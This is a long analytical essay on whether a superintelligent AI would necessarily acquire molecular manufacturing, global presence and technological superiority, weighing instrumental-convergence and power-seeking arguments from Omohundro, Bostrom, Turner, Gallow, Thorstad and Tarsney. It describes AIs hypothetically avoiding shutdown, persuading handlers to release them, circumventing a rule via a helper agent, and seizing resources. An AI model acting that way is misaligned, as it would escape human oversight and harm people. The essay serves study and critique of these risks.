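# Whether a superintelligent AI would necessarily acquire molecular manufacturing, a global presence and superior technology in every area

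## The claim and what "necessarily" could mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work, from scientific research to persuasion. Since the 1990s, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have often expected that a superintelligent AI would soon build factories that place matter atom by atom, extend its activity across the world, and overtake human technology in every field. This forecast is easily confused with the stronger claim that any superintelligence would have these powers simply because it is so intelligent, whatever its goals, equipment and surroundings. If the powers depend on further conditions, a superintelligence could lack them when one of those conditions isn't met.

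### Early statements of the claim

The basic idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, quoted by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in the 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*. In the 1960s Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. It would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's argument covers designing the machines, but not who would manufacture them or with what.

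The philosopher Nick Bostrom added manufacturing to the claim. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) thought it "not implausible" that superhuman AI would quickly lead to strong nanotechnology, if such a thing is feasible at all, because the AI "could tell us how to go about it". In this version, people do the building on the AI's advice. Bostrom also expected strong nanotechnology to lead to superhuman AI, since people could use it to build fast structural copies of the best human brains. In *FAQ*, a short entry on superintelligence, Bostrom (1998) repeated Good's line about the last invention, because superintelligences would carry on science and technology more efficiently than humans.

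The sweeping version of the claim dates from 2003, when Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the first superintelligence would probably quickly develop every technology people could then foresee, along with many nobody had thought of. Bostrom named mature molecular manufacturing among the foreseeable technologies and listed its possible uses: very powerful computers, weapons probably able to disarm a nuclear power safely, self-reproducing interstellar probes, an end to aging and disease, fine control of human mood, the copying of brains into computers, the revival of frozen patients, and fully realistic virtual reality.

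Six years later, in the brief essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that a superintelligence "could", rather than the earlier "will", quickly develop all sorts of theoretically possible technologies, with advanced molecular manufacturing first on the list. This is a much weaker claim, because being able to develop a technology doesn't mean doing so. The claim that a superintelligence will develop these technologies also requires a motive and an opportunity.

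### Terms

The definition of superintelligence covers only cognition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the ablest people in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Owning a thousand factories therefore does not make a company a superintelligence, and the definition allows for a superintelligence that has no factory at all.

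A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. If someone saves money to travel, money is an instrumental goal, and travel, or something travel brings, is the final goal. A broad goal is a final goal that more resources or better technology can almost always serve further. The standard example, from Bostrom's 2003 paper, is a machine whose sole aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. However many it has made, it can make more with more metal. A machine whose only goal is to find the answer to one physics problem seems able to meet that goal in full before long.

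Molecular manufacturing means making large products under programmed control by guiding chemical reactions so that each atom or small group of atoms goes to a chosen place. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, uses its newer name, "atomically precise manufacturing". "Nanotechnology" is a broader term that also covers carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunneling microscopes, as the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy points out.

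Global presence is the ability to sense, compute and act in most parts of the world. Being used everywhere is a weaker condition, because people in every country may question a system that runs in a few buildings and moves nothing outside them.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine would be one only if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Two equally able superintelligences in rival countries would therefore not be singletons, even if both had a global presence.

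### Four readings of "necessarily"

To say that a superintelligence would necessarily acquire these things could mean any of the following.

1. It is true by definition: a mind without them would not count as a superintelligence.
2. Physics guarantees it, given enough intelligence.
3. Instrumental reasoning favors it: an agent with almost any final goal would have reason to get them.
4. It is the outcome to expect unless something prevents it.

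If "necessarily" means "by definition", the claim is false for possessions such as a factory or a global presence. Suppose engineers run a superintelligence on one computer in a locked room. It has no hands, network connection or money, and it can only receive typed text and display text on a screen. It is a superintelligence by definition because it proves theorems, designs engines and makes plans better than any human alive, yet it has no factory and is present in only one room. Anyone who replies that it is not "really" superintelligent until it owns a factory has changed the meaning of the word.

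Bostrom described nearly this case in 2003, calling it a "fettered superintelligence", and suggested that it might persuade its handlers to release it. Perhaps it would, but that is a prediction about how the handlers would behave, which we can't settle by definition.

The definitional reading is more plausible for skills. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than people are. This is correct if inventing means the mental part of the work, such as conceiving a design, finding its flaws and planning the tests. If it also includes building a working device, the machine in the locked room is again a counterexample. "Superior technology" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean knowing how to make better devices or having them, and a shipwrecked engineer may know how to build a radio without having one.

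The fact that a technology is physically possible does not guarantee that a superintelligent AI would acquire it. Physical possibility means that some arrangement of matter would do the job and some series of steps leads to it, but those steps may not be available from every starting point. A machine in a locked room is subject to the same laws of nature as one that controls a robotic workshop, but only the second can start work right away. The claim that enough intelligence guarantees the technology is also empty if "enough" means whatever amount would suffice. If it means a definite amount, someone has to show that this amount suffices and that AI will reach it. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, allowed that AI research might run into diminishing returns after the easy gains.

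A defender of the physical reading can answer that nobody would build a mind with no way to affect the world, since it would be useless. The same 2000 article says an effective AI needs hardware, software, and input and output mechanisms. Bostrom called the last trivial because cameras, speakers and robotic arms already exist. But whoever runs a particular AI decides, at least at first, whether it controls any of them. This leaves a conditional claim, that enough intelligence with enough tools and materials to start with would lead to the technology. How much it would need to start with depends on chemistry, engineering and economics.

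The instrumental reading concerns motives. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, very different agents would want some of the same things, and better technology is one of the usual candidates. Bostrom applied a version of this thesis to whole civilizations in 1997, arguing that whatever a civilization values, it can have more of it by colonizing space than by staying at home. He argued that expansion is also safer, because an aggressive neighbor might otherwise arrive first. He considered the objection that there might be some sound reason against indiscriminate expansion, and that every superhuman AI might find it. He allowed that this was possible, but thought that the case against expansion faced "an extremely uphill battle", since it would be extraordinary if none of several billion civilizations ever launched a self-reproducing probe.

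That reply depends on there being billions of civilizations. If one in a million is inclined to expand, then about a thousand in a billion will be, and we should see signs of them in the sky. The same odds would make a single AI very unlikely to expand. A prediction about the first superintelligence on Earth therefore has to rest on that AI's goals, and not all goals call for expansion. The 1997 paper describes, for example, a machine that wants only its own pleasure and can rewire itself. It would switch the pleasure on directly and lose all interest in the problem its makers had set, at least if it expected them not to interfere.

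An AI can have a very strong reason to want something without getting it. For example, a machine in a locked room may have excellent reasons to want a factory and still not have one.

Reading "necessarily" as "unless something prevents it" comes closest to what Bostrom wrote, since his 2003 sentence opens with "It is likely". This claim allows exceptions, so one superintelligence confined to a locked room would not refute it. But if a shortage of energy, a lack of interest and a hostile army all count as preventing the outcome, no course of events could count against the claim. To make it testable, one has to state in advance which conditions must hold.

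### The argument in five premises

For molecular manufacturing, the list comes to five:

1. The technology is physically possible.
2. The AI has reason to want it.
3. The AI can work out how to build it.
4. The AI has the material means: tools, feedstock, energy, and either machines or people to act for it.
5. Nobody forestalls the AI or matches it.

If all five premises hold, the AI gets the technology and is alone in having it. The last premise combines two conditions. If somebody forestalls the AI, it never gets the technology. If somebody matches it, the AI still has molecular manufacturing but no lead, which matters for whether its technology is superior and whether it could be a singleton.

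The early literature touches on most of these points, usually only briefly. Bostrom's "if such is feasible" expresses the premise about physical possibility, and the remark that an AI could tell people how to go about it expresses the premise about design. Material means came up in 1998 in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson's collection of comments on Vinge's ideas. The physicist Gregory Benford thought that superhuman minds would still need to deal with the rest of humanity to command physical power. Vinge disagreed, finding it plausible that they "would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not especially depend on the people left behind. Neither offered a calculation. In the same replies, Vinge imagined two states with rival military programs, each convinced that final victory goes to whoever reaches superintelligence first. In a race that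 close, the runner-up might match the winner within weeks, or take desperate steps to stop it.

The claim depends mainly on different premises for each of the three possessions. Global presence is plainly possible, since communications satellites and undersea cables already span the planet, and the open questions are about means and rivals. It is disputed whether molecular manufacturing is physically possible, and achieving it would not provide every other technology. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that Drexler told the charity evaluator that the concept does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. Superiority in every area is the most demanding of the three, because the premises have to hold in each area and a single exception would make the claim false as stated.

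Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much confidence the conclusion can bear. Nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose each premise is 90% likely and the five are independent, so that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others. The chance that all hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%. Someone who is confident on every single point should be only moderately confident of the result. At 95% each, the product is about 77%, and at 80% each it is about 33%.

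It is doubtful that the premises are independent, though. If they aren't, and each of the five has a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion's probability could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50% if no two premises ever fail together, because the five 10% chances of failure then add up. It is 90% if they always fail together, and it can't be higher, because the conclusion can't be more likely than any one premise. Bostrom made the same point about why people see no sign of extraterrestrial civilizations, writing that the answer to the main question can be no more certain than the answer to its most uncertain subquestion.

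There are reasons to expect that if one premise fails, others will too. If physics forbids a technology, no AI can work out how to build it. An AI that could solve the design problem would probably also be good at earning money, persuading suppliers and outplanning opponents. In the extreme case, an AI that can design the factory always gets the means to build it and defeats its rivals. The last three premises then become one, and the figure rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

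Other links lower the figure. The AI with the strongest reasons to want powerful technology may also alarm people the most, and they would then try harder to stop it. If a technology is easy to build, rivals can easily build it too.

Much of this difficulty goes away if the estimator takes the premises in order and asks how likely each one is given that all the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these estimates gives the right answer without assuming independence, and five conditional estimates of 90% do give 59%. The estimator must then answer the question about rivals assuming that the AI already has the motive, the design and the means, which is not what most people picture when asked whether a government could stop an AI.

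The number of premises is not evidence in itself. Someone who wanted a lower figure could split "material means" into tools, feedstock and energy, give each 90%, and bring that one premise down to 73%. Any estimate for material means also has to count alternative routes. For example, an AI with no equipment of its own may still get its factory because its owners want the factory's products and pay for it.

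## Why an AI with broad goals would want better technology and more resources

The claim that a superintelligent AI would work toward molecular manufacturing, or toward better technology in general, depends on the AI having some other goal that the technology would serve. Two papers, from 2007 and 2012, gave this argument its standard form, and philosophers and computer scientists have since tried to find out how much of it they can prove.

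### From chess to matter and energy

The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", including drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He laid out the steps of the argument in a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a robot that only wants to play chess.

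The argument starts with any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Some of those actions change the system itself. If a game-playing robot finds a more efficient algorithm, it will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to look for one. But a careless change could also alter the goal. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and, after a mutation or a malicious suggestion, starts burning them. Its whole future would then go badly by its original standard. A self-improving system therefore has reason to state its goal precisely and protect it from change.

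Omohundro formalized an agent's goals as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving between the three cities, burning fuel without ending up better off. Competitors can exploit such flaws, and Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove even those that nobody had exploited yet.

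A robot whose only goal is to play chess can't play if somebody switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), so the robot will want these too. Because its goal concerns only chess, it has no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would want money to pay for chess books and tutors, and that it would want resources quickly, because an agent that gets them sooner can use them longer and keep others from using them.

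The step about consistency is the weakest. An agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. But the robot can want a faster computer without having perfectly consistent preferences, as long as it recognizes that one would help. The argument does require a system that can plan actions outside the game. An ordinary chess program only compares legal moves, so it won't try to buy hardware, however well it plays.

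### Technology that repays its cost

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the argument with more qualifications. He began with the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. We therefore can't infer its final goals from its intelligence, but Bostrom thought we could still predict some of its instrumental goals. He called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

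One of the values on his list is "technological perfection". In the simplest sense, better technology lets an agent more efficiently turn given inputs into outputs it values. A software agent might want algorithms that let it think faster on the same hardware. An agent that has to build things might want engineering methods that make a wider range of structures more reliably and with less material and energy.

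Bostrom added that the benefits have to outweigh the disadvantages, including the expense and effort of obtaining the technology, learning to use it and fitting it in with existing equipment. Depending on an agent's goals, a technology that is better by engineering standards can still leave that agent worse off. Mechanical looms made cloth more cheaply, but the handloom weavers who opposed them had sound instrumental reasons, because the looms made their skills worthless.

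The paper's strong claim concerns a singleton, the single decision-maker without serious rivals that Bostrom had described in 2006. A superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect any technologies that helped it shape the world to its preferences. Bostrom thought these would probably include self-replicating spacecraft, and he judged that molecular nanotechnology, "or some alternative still more capable physical manufacturing technology", could serve an extremely wide range of goals. The singleton has reason to want an efficient and versatile way of making things, so if some other method did the job better, it would have no reason to develop molecular manufacturing as well.

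Bostrom also gave five reasons a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. The examples below about rebellion and weapons are his, and the others are added for illustration.

1. It foresees no use for the technology. A singleton that only wants to calculate digits of pi would have no use for a cure for baldness.
2. Development would cost more than the result is worth to it. If it cares almost entirely about the next ten years, it won't spend fifty years on a starship.
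3. One of its final values requires it to abstain. A singleton that wants nobody to alter the human genome would not develop tools for rewriting it.
4. It isn't certain of remaining stable. A world government might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier, or easy ways of producing weapons of mass destruction, which could do terrible damage if the government broke up.
5. It has made a binding commitment. While it still had rivals, it may have promised them never to build self-reproducing machines, in a way that it can't undo now that they are gone.

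A general-purpose manufacturing method would seldom be useless to an AI. The AI would be more likely to forgo it for fear of instability, since equipment that makes many products cheaply may also make weapons cheaply. A singleton would also lack one of the most common motives for developing technology today, the fear that somebody else will do it first.

### Why a modest goal might not limit acquisition

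People often gather more than they need in order to gain status, mates and influence. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with no society to impress might still want more than it needs to run its own mind. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything it has a use for, such as faster computation, backup copies or defenses, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

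Expansion would also take fewer resources. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself from the material it finds, it needs only one successful launch, because the copies can continue the expansion. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each additional star system added little. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that cares only about one small region, perhaps its home planet. It could still use distant resources to calculate better plans for that region and to build stronger defenses around it.

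Even an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips could use more resources. After making them, it can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, so it can spend more resources on checking, and then on checking the checks. Suppose it starts out 99% sure and each round of tests removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. Its confidence rises to 99.9% after the first round, 99.99% after the second and 99.999% after the third. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and an agent that maximizes expected utility will take any gain that has no downside.

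The argument depends largely on the last condition. If a round of tests has a downside that outweighs any gain in confidence below 0.05 percentage points, the agent will run the first two rounds, which add 0.9 and 0.09 points, and skip the third, which adds only 0.009. Bostrom therefore restricted the example to cases where acquisition has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility. This is difficult for a designer because an agent whose goal mentions only paperclips doesn't count using electricity or land, or disrupting other people's plans, as a downside. Some downsides would remain, because a test might bend a paperclip, and a large building project might prompt somebody to switch the machine off.

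An agent's situation can also weaken its reasons to seek more resources. Agents that lack the technology to expand with little effort, or to turn raw matter into useful equipment, "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest in getting more. The difficulty of building a first industrial base therefore affects whether an agent would want to expand, as well as whether it could. Agents with rivals of similar power may also hold back. If others have already claimed the accessible resources, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonize, and Bostrom conceded that we don't fully understand what a superintelligence should do if it suspects that others like it exist.

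The case for unlimited acquisition is most convincing for an agent that already has excellent technology and no opponents. A new AI that runs on a company's computers is in a very different position, because it has competitors and its owners can shut it down. It may still want better technology very much, since a decisive lead would change that position. Bostrom expected that an agent with fairly unbounded goals that might become the first superintelligence would place a very high instrumental value on improving its own mind. But such an agent has to weigh the possible gains against the chance of failure and against whatever it could achieve by cooperating.

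### Three outcomes against one

Mathematical work on convergence begins from the idea that most goals favor keeping one's options open. Suppose an agent stands before two doors. Behind the first is a single outcome, and behind the second it may choose among three. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The best one lies behind the second door with probability

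3 / (3 + 1) = 3/4.

With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the figure would be 99%.

This is a tendency across possible goals. One agent in four prefers the single outcome, and more intelligence would not change its choice, which is already correct given its goals. The three-in-four probability of preferring the option with three outcomes also depends on the agent valuing those outcomes differently. If they differ only in the color of the walls and the agent doesn't care about color, that probability falls to one half.

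Here the extra options already exist and cost nothing. An agent that builds a factory has to pay to create them. Suppose it already has the single outcome and can add the other three at a cost *c*, with all values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It will pay only if the best new outcome is better than the old one by more than *c*. The best of three such values has probability density 3*m*², and the old value lies more than *c* below *m* with probability *m* − *c*. Integrating the product from *c* to 1 gives

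P(the agent pays) = 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4.

The share of agents that would pursue the project is again 75% if the cost is zero, about 50% if it is 0.25 (a quarter of the full range of values), and about 27% if it is 0.5. If the project also has a 50% chance of failing, the expected gain is halved, so a cost of 0.25 deters as many agents as a cost of 0.5 would if success were certain.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version for Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice. Such a process has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. At 0 the agent cares only about the next state, and near 1 it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. The power of a state *s*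 is then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average runs over possible reward functions. *V*\*(*s*) is the most discounted reward that the agent can collect from *s* onward. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent has no control over it, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an inescapable dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

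Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by taking a reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabeled copy of all those available after a second. Under certain conditions on how the two sets of futures connect, at least as many reassignments make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. It follows that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because it is a single state with no exit. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost reaches one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, though few resemble the game's own score.

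A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), quantified this tendency in a small environment with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can remain. At least three-quarters of the reassignments make avoiding shutdown optimal, the same proportion as with the two doors.

These theorems concern agents that always act optimally in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents who care about the long run would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they stated that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also showed that seeking more power is not always optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of randomly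 drawn reward functions. The more powerful state lies on a detour, which an agent has no reason to take if it can reach its favorite outcome directly.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects to this way of counting states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Accepting this would mean there is an easy way to make AI harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, but this gives up the assumption that every state counts separately, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

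The second reply seems right, but it weakens the argument about technology less than it weakens the argument about shutdown, because factories and energy supplies lead to outcomes that really differ, such as a bridge, a vaccine or a telescope. Still, if the reply is right, the number of states in a model doesn't show how strong an agent's preference is. That depends on which differences the agent cares about, so judging it requires some knowledge of the agent's goals.

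### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In his definition, Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. The philosopher Gallow distinguishes the two in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. To predict what an agent will pursue, one needs to know what it would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

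Gallow tested the behavioral claim by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision, whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favor the first and infinitely many favor the second. Gallow points out that this alone doesn't refute Bostrom, since the thesis concerns what is likely. He then looked for acts that Sia would choose more often than chance predicts. He found that she is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward acts that give her more choices later. He found no such bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

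A one-off decision is a poor test of the value of resources, because there is no later stage at which to use them. Sequential decisions are a fairer test, and the bias they show toward having more choices later is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Gallow doesn't equate this with a bias toward resources or power, though the two may overlap in particular decisions. When a commenter in an online discussion argued that most random desires would favor gaining control early and using it later, Gallow answered that he was not at all confident what they would favor in the decision at issue. The biases can also conflict. Gallow discussed a case where acts favored by one bias also left more to chance, which another bias counts against, and wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out". A long research project often involves the same conflict, since it may open many new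 possibilities but its results are hard to predict.

Defenders of convergence sometimes reply that a superintelligence would face much lower costs than people do. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about Sia's desires. This is correct for costs such as breaking a promise or clearing a forest, which only some agents mind. It is less convincing for time and materials, because any agent with other uses for steel benefits from building the same machine with half as much.

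Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can also want more of something without wanting an unlimited amount. Most people want to earn a salary, but very few will rob someone for money, and hardly any try to take over the world. Someone who argues that an AI would acquire resources without limit must therefore show that nothing else it cares about would stop it.

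### When more power has no clear meaning

The most careful defense of convergence is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney asks whether any notion of power would attract agents whose goals we know nothing about. His agents maximize expected utility in a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. He assumes that each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent among all outcomes. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes.

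He proved two main positive results. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and some others besides, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second, though many agents will place no value on the extra lotteries. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, a random agent will choose it with probability 1.

As an example of the second case, suppose there are three possible outcomes. With its present equipment, an agent can raise the probability of whichever it likes best to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. With a better power supply, it could reach 80%, leaving 10% for each. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes prefers the better supply and will take some risk to get it. If it values its favorite at 1 and the others at 0, the supply raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8, and it will accept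 up to a 25% chance of ending up with a utility of 0. If it instead values the second-best outcome at 0.9, its expected utility rises from 0.78 to 0.89, and it will accept a risk of up to about 12%.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to expanding an agent's options without removing any, though he acknowledges that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Few actual choices work this way, because taking one path usually means giving up something another would have left open. He proved that when two positions share some options but each also offers some the other lacks, no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

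Different goals call for different kinds of power. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either eliminate one, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that considers one outcome worthless and the other three perfect should eliminate the worthless one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that considers one outcome perfect and the other three worthless should make the perfect one more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither option therefore provides more power regardless of the agent's goals.

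It is also hard to predict which technologies an AI would develop. An agent whose goals are easily satisfied may care most about preventing a few disasters, and so would put monitoring and defense ahead of new factories, while one whose goals are hard to satisfy may want manufacturing capacity above everything else. Both have reason to want better technology, but they would develop it in different fields and to different degrees.

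Tarsney found one situation in which the ranking problem largely disappears. Absolute power, the ability to guarantee any outcome, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximizes expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI with a good chance of getting such power would therefore be tempted under most goals, unless its other prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious drawbacks. In a world with many strong agents, where a bid for power is dangerous and closes off other good options, convergence may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do. This fits with Bostrom making his strong claim about singletons.

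### Goals with built-in limits

Four kinds of narrower goal show how far the motive to acquire technology and resources depends on having a broad one.

An agent with a bounded goal, such as making 32 paperclips, needs no more material once the job is done, but it may still want to be certain that it has succeeded. A designer could remove that motive by telling the agent to stop once it is 99% sure. The agent would then have no reason to keep acquiring resources, but also no reason not to, so the limit would hold only if the agent followed an explicit instruction to stop.

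A deadline rules out investments that take too long. If an agent can spend ten days building a tool that doubles its working speed, the tool saves time only on jobs that would otherwise take more than twenty days. Gallow imagines an AI that only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would be irrational for it, because the milk would arrive later. It may still want a bicycle, since deadlines discourage slow projects such as building new industries far more than they discourage taking something useful that is already within reach.

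With a steep discount rate, distant benefits lose most of their value. If an agent counts each year half as much as the one before, a unit of benefit ten years away is worth 1/1,024 of a unit now, so a factory that uses one unit today and produces its benefits in a decade must return more than 1,024. At a discount of 5% a year, it would need to return about 1.7. In the limit where only the next state matters, the tendency that Turner and colleagues found disappears from their basic example if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Bostrom noted that an agent that discounts future benefits also discounts the future use of resources, so both the resources needed to launch a spacecraft in a hundred million years and the benefits of launching it count for almost nothing today. A constant discount rate therefore gives the agent no date at which to stop expanding,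 though it can keep the agent from starting if each investment takes too long to produce benefits.

A goal that forbids side effects gives an AI the strongest reason not to acquire resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a goal of using as few resources as possible among the exceptions to Omohundro's argument. An agent that counts every disturbance as a loss has a reason not to build factories, and that reason gets stronger with each one. Omohundro doubted that a rule of this kind would hold, at least as a way of preventing self-improvement, because an AI with a revulsion against changing its own code might build another agent to do the modified computing for it.

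His doubt is justified if the rule covers only what the AI does directly, because the AI can then follow the rule and still get the result. The doubt is much weaker if the AI objects to the result no matter who causes it, since a helper that built the factory would make things worse by the AI's own standard. Even this AI might want instruments and computing power to predict and prevent disturbances, so it would also need to count the effects of its precautions. Tarsney allows that an AI might also have a basic aversion to seeking power. In that case, no kind of power would be certain to attract every agent, although someone who doesn't know an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction.

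Developers train real AI systems toward purposes that people chose, rather than drawing their goals at random, but the training can go wrong. To illustrate this, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and it refused, answering that the aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. This is weak evidence about behavior, since the model was only answering a question and had no laboratory or budget. Still, GPT-4o did read limits into an instruction that doesn't state them. Whether a much more capable AI would respect those limits when it could gain a lot by ignoring them depends on what its training has led it to care about, which none of the theorems describe.

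## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Some critics doubt that intelligence would give an AI a way to get the better technology it wants. Physicists are very good at solving problems, but the people who run the world are those with armies, budgets and the obedience of others. If intelligence and power are so loosely connected among humans, an AI far more intelligent than us might not be more powerful.

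### Ability, knowledge, equipment and power

Draining a flooded mine takes several things that people often lump together. It takes the problem-solving ability to work out a method when the usual one doesn't suit the shaft, knowledge, such as the fact that no suction pump can raise water more than about ten meters, and equipment, including a pump, pipes and fuel. Power over the environment is the ability to get the mine dry, which usually also requires the owner's permission or enough force to do without it.

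Power depends on problem-solving ability, knowledge, equipment and permission, and to some extent more of one can make up for less of another. A clever engineer with only weak pumps can drain a mine by placing one every few meters, each lifting the water to the next. A plodding worker with a strong pump and a manual can also drain it, but a genius with bare hands can't. The definition of superintelligence guarantees only problem-solving ability. A superintelligence will usually gain knowledge if it has something to read or observe, but it has to get equipment and permission from elsewhere.

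In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel realized that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. This definition makes it trivially true that intelligence brings power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the claim needs evidence, and Patel thinks the evidence is weak. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

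### The argument of Narayanan and Kapoor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to placing mice, apes, humans and superintelligent machines on a single scale of intelligence, because intelligence is not well defined across species and cannot be measured on one line. Their more important objection is that the effects of AI depend on power, which the scale does not show. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Humans have gained an enormous amount of power over their history by making and mastering tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool, so they argue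 that better AI should give people more power. They therefore see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who work with its help.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Its example is air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although better technology exists and the delay is very expensive. The old technology remains because many organizations would have to change together to replace it, and a more intelligent computer program would not by itself make them do so.

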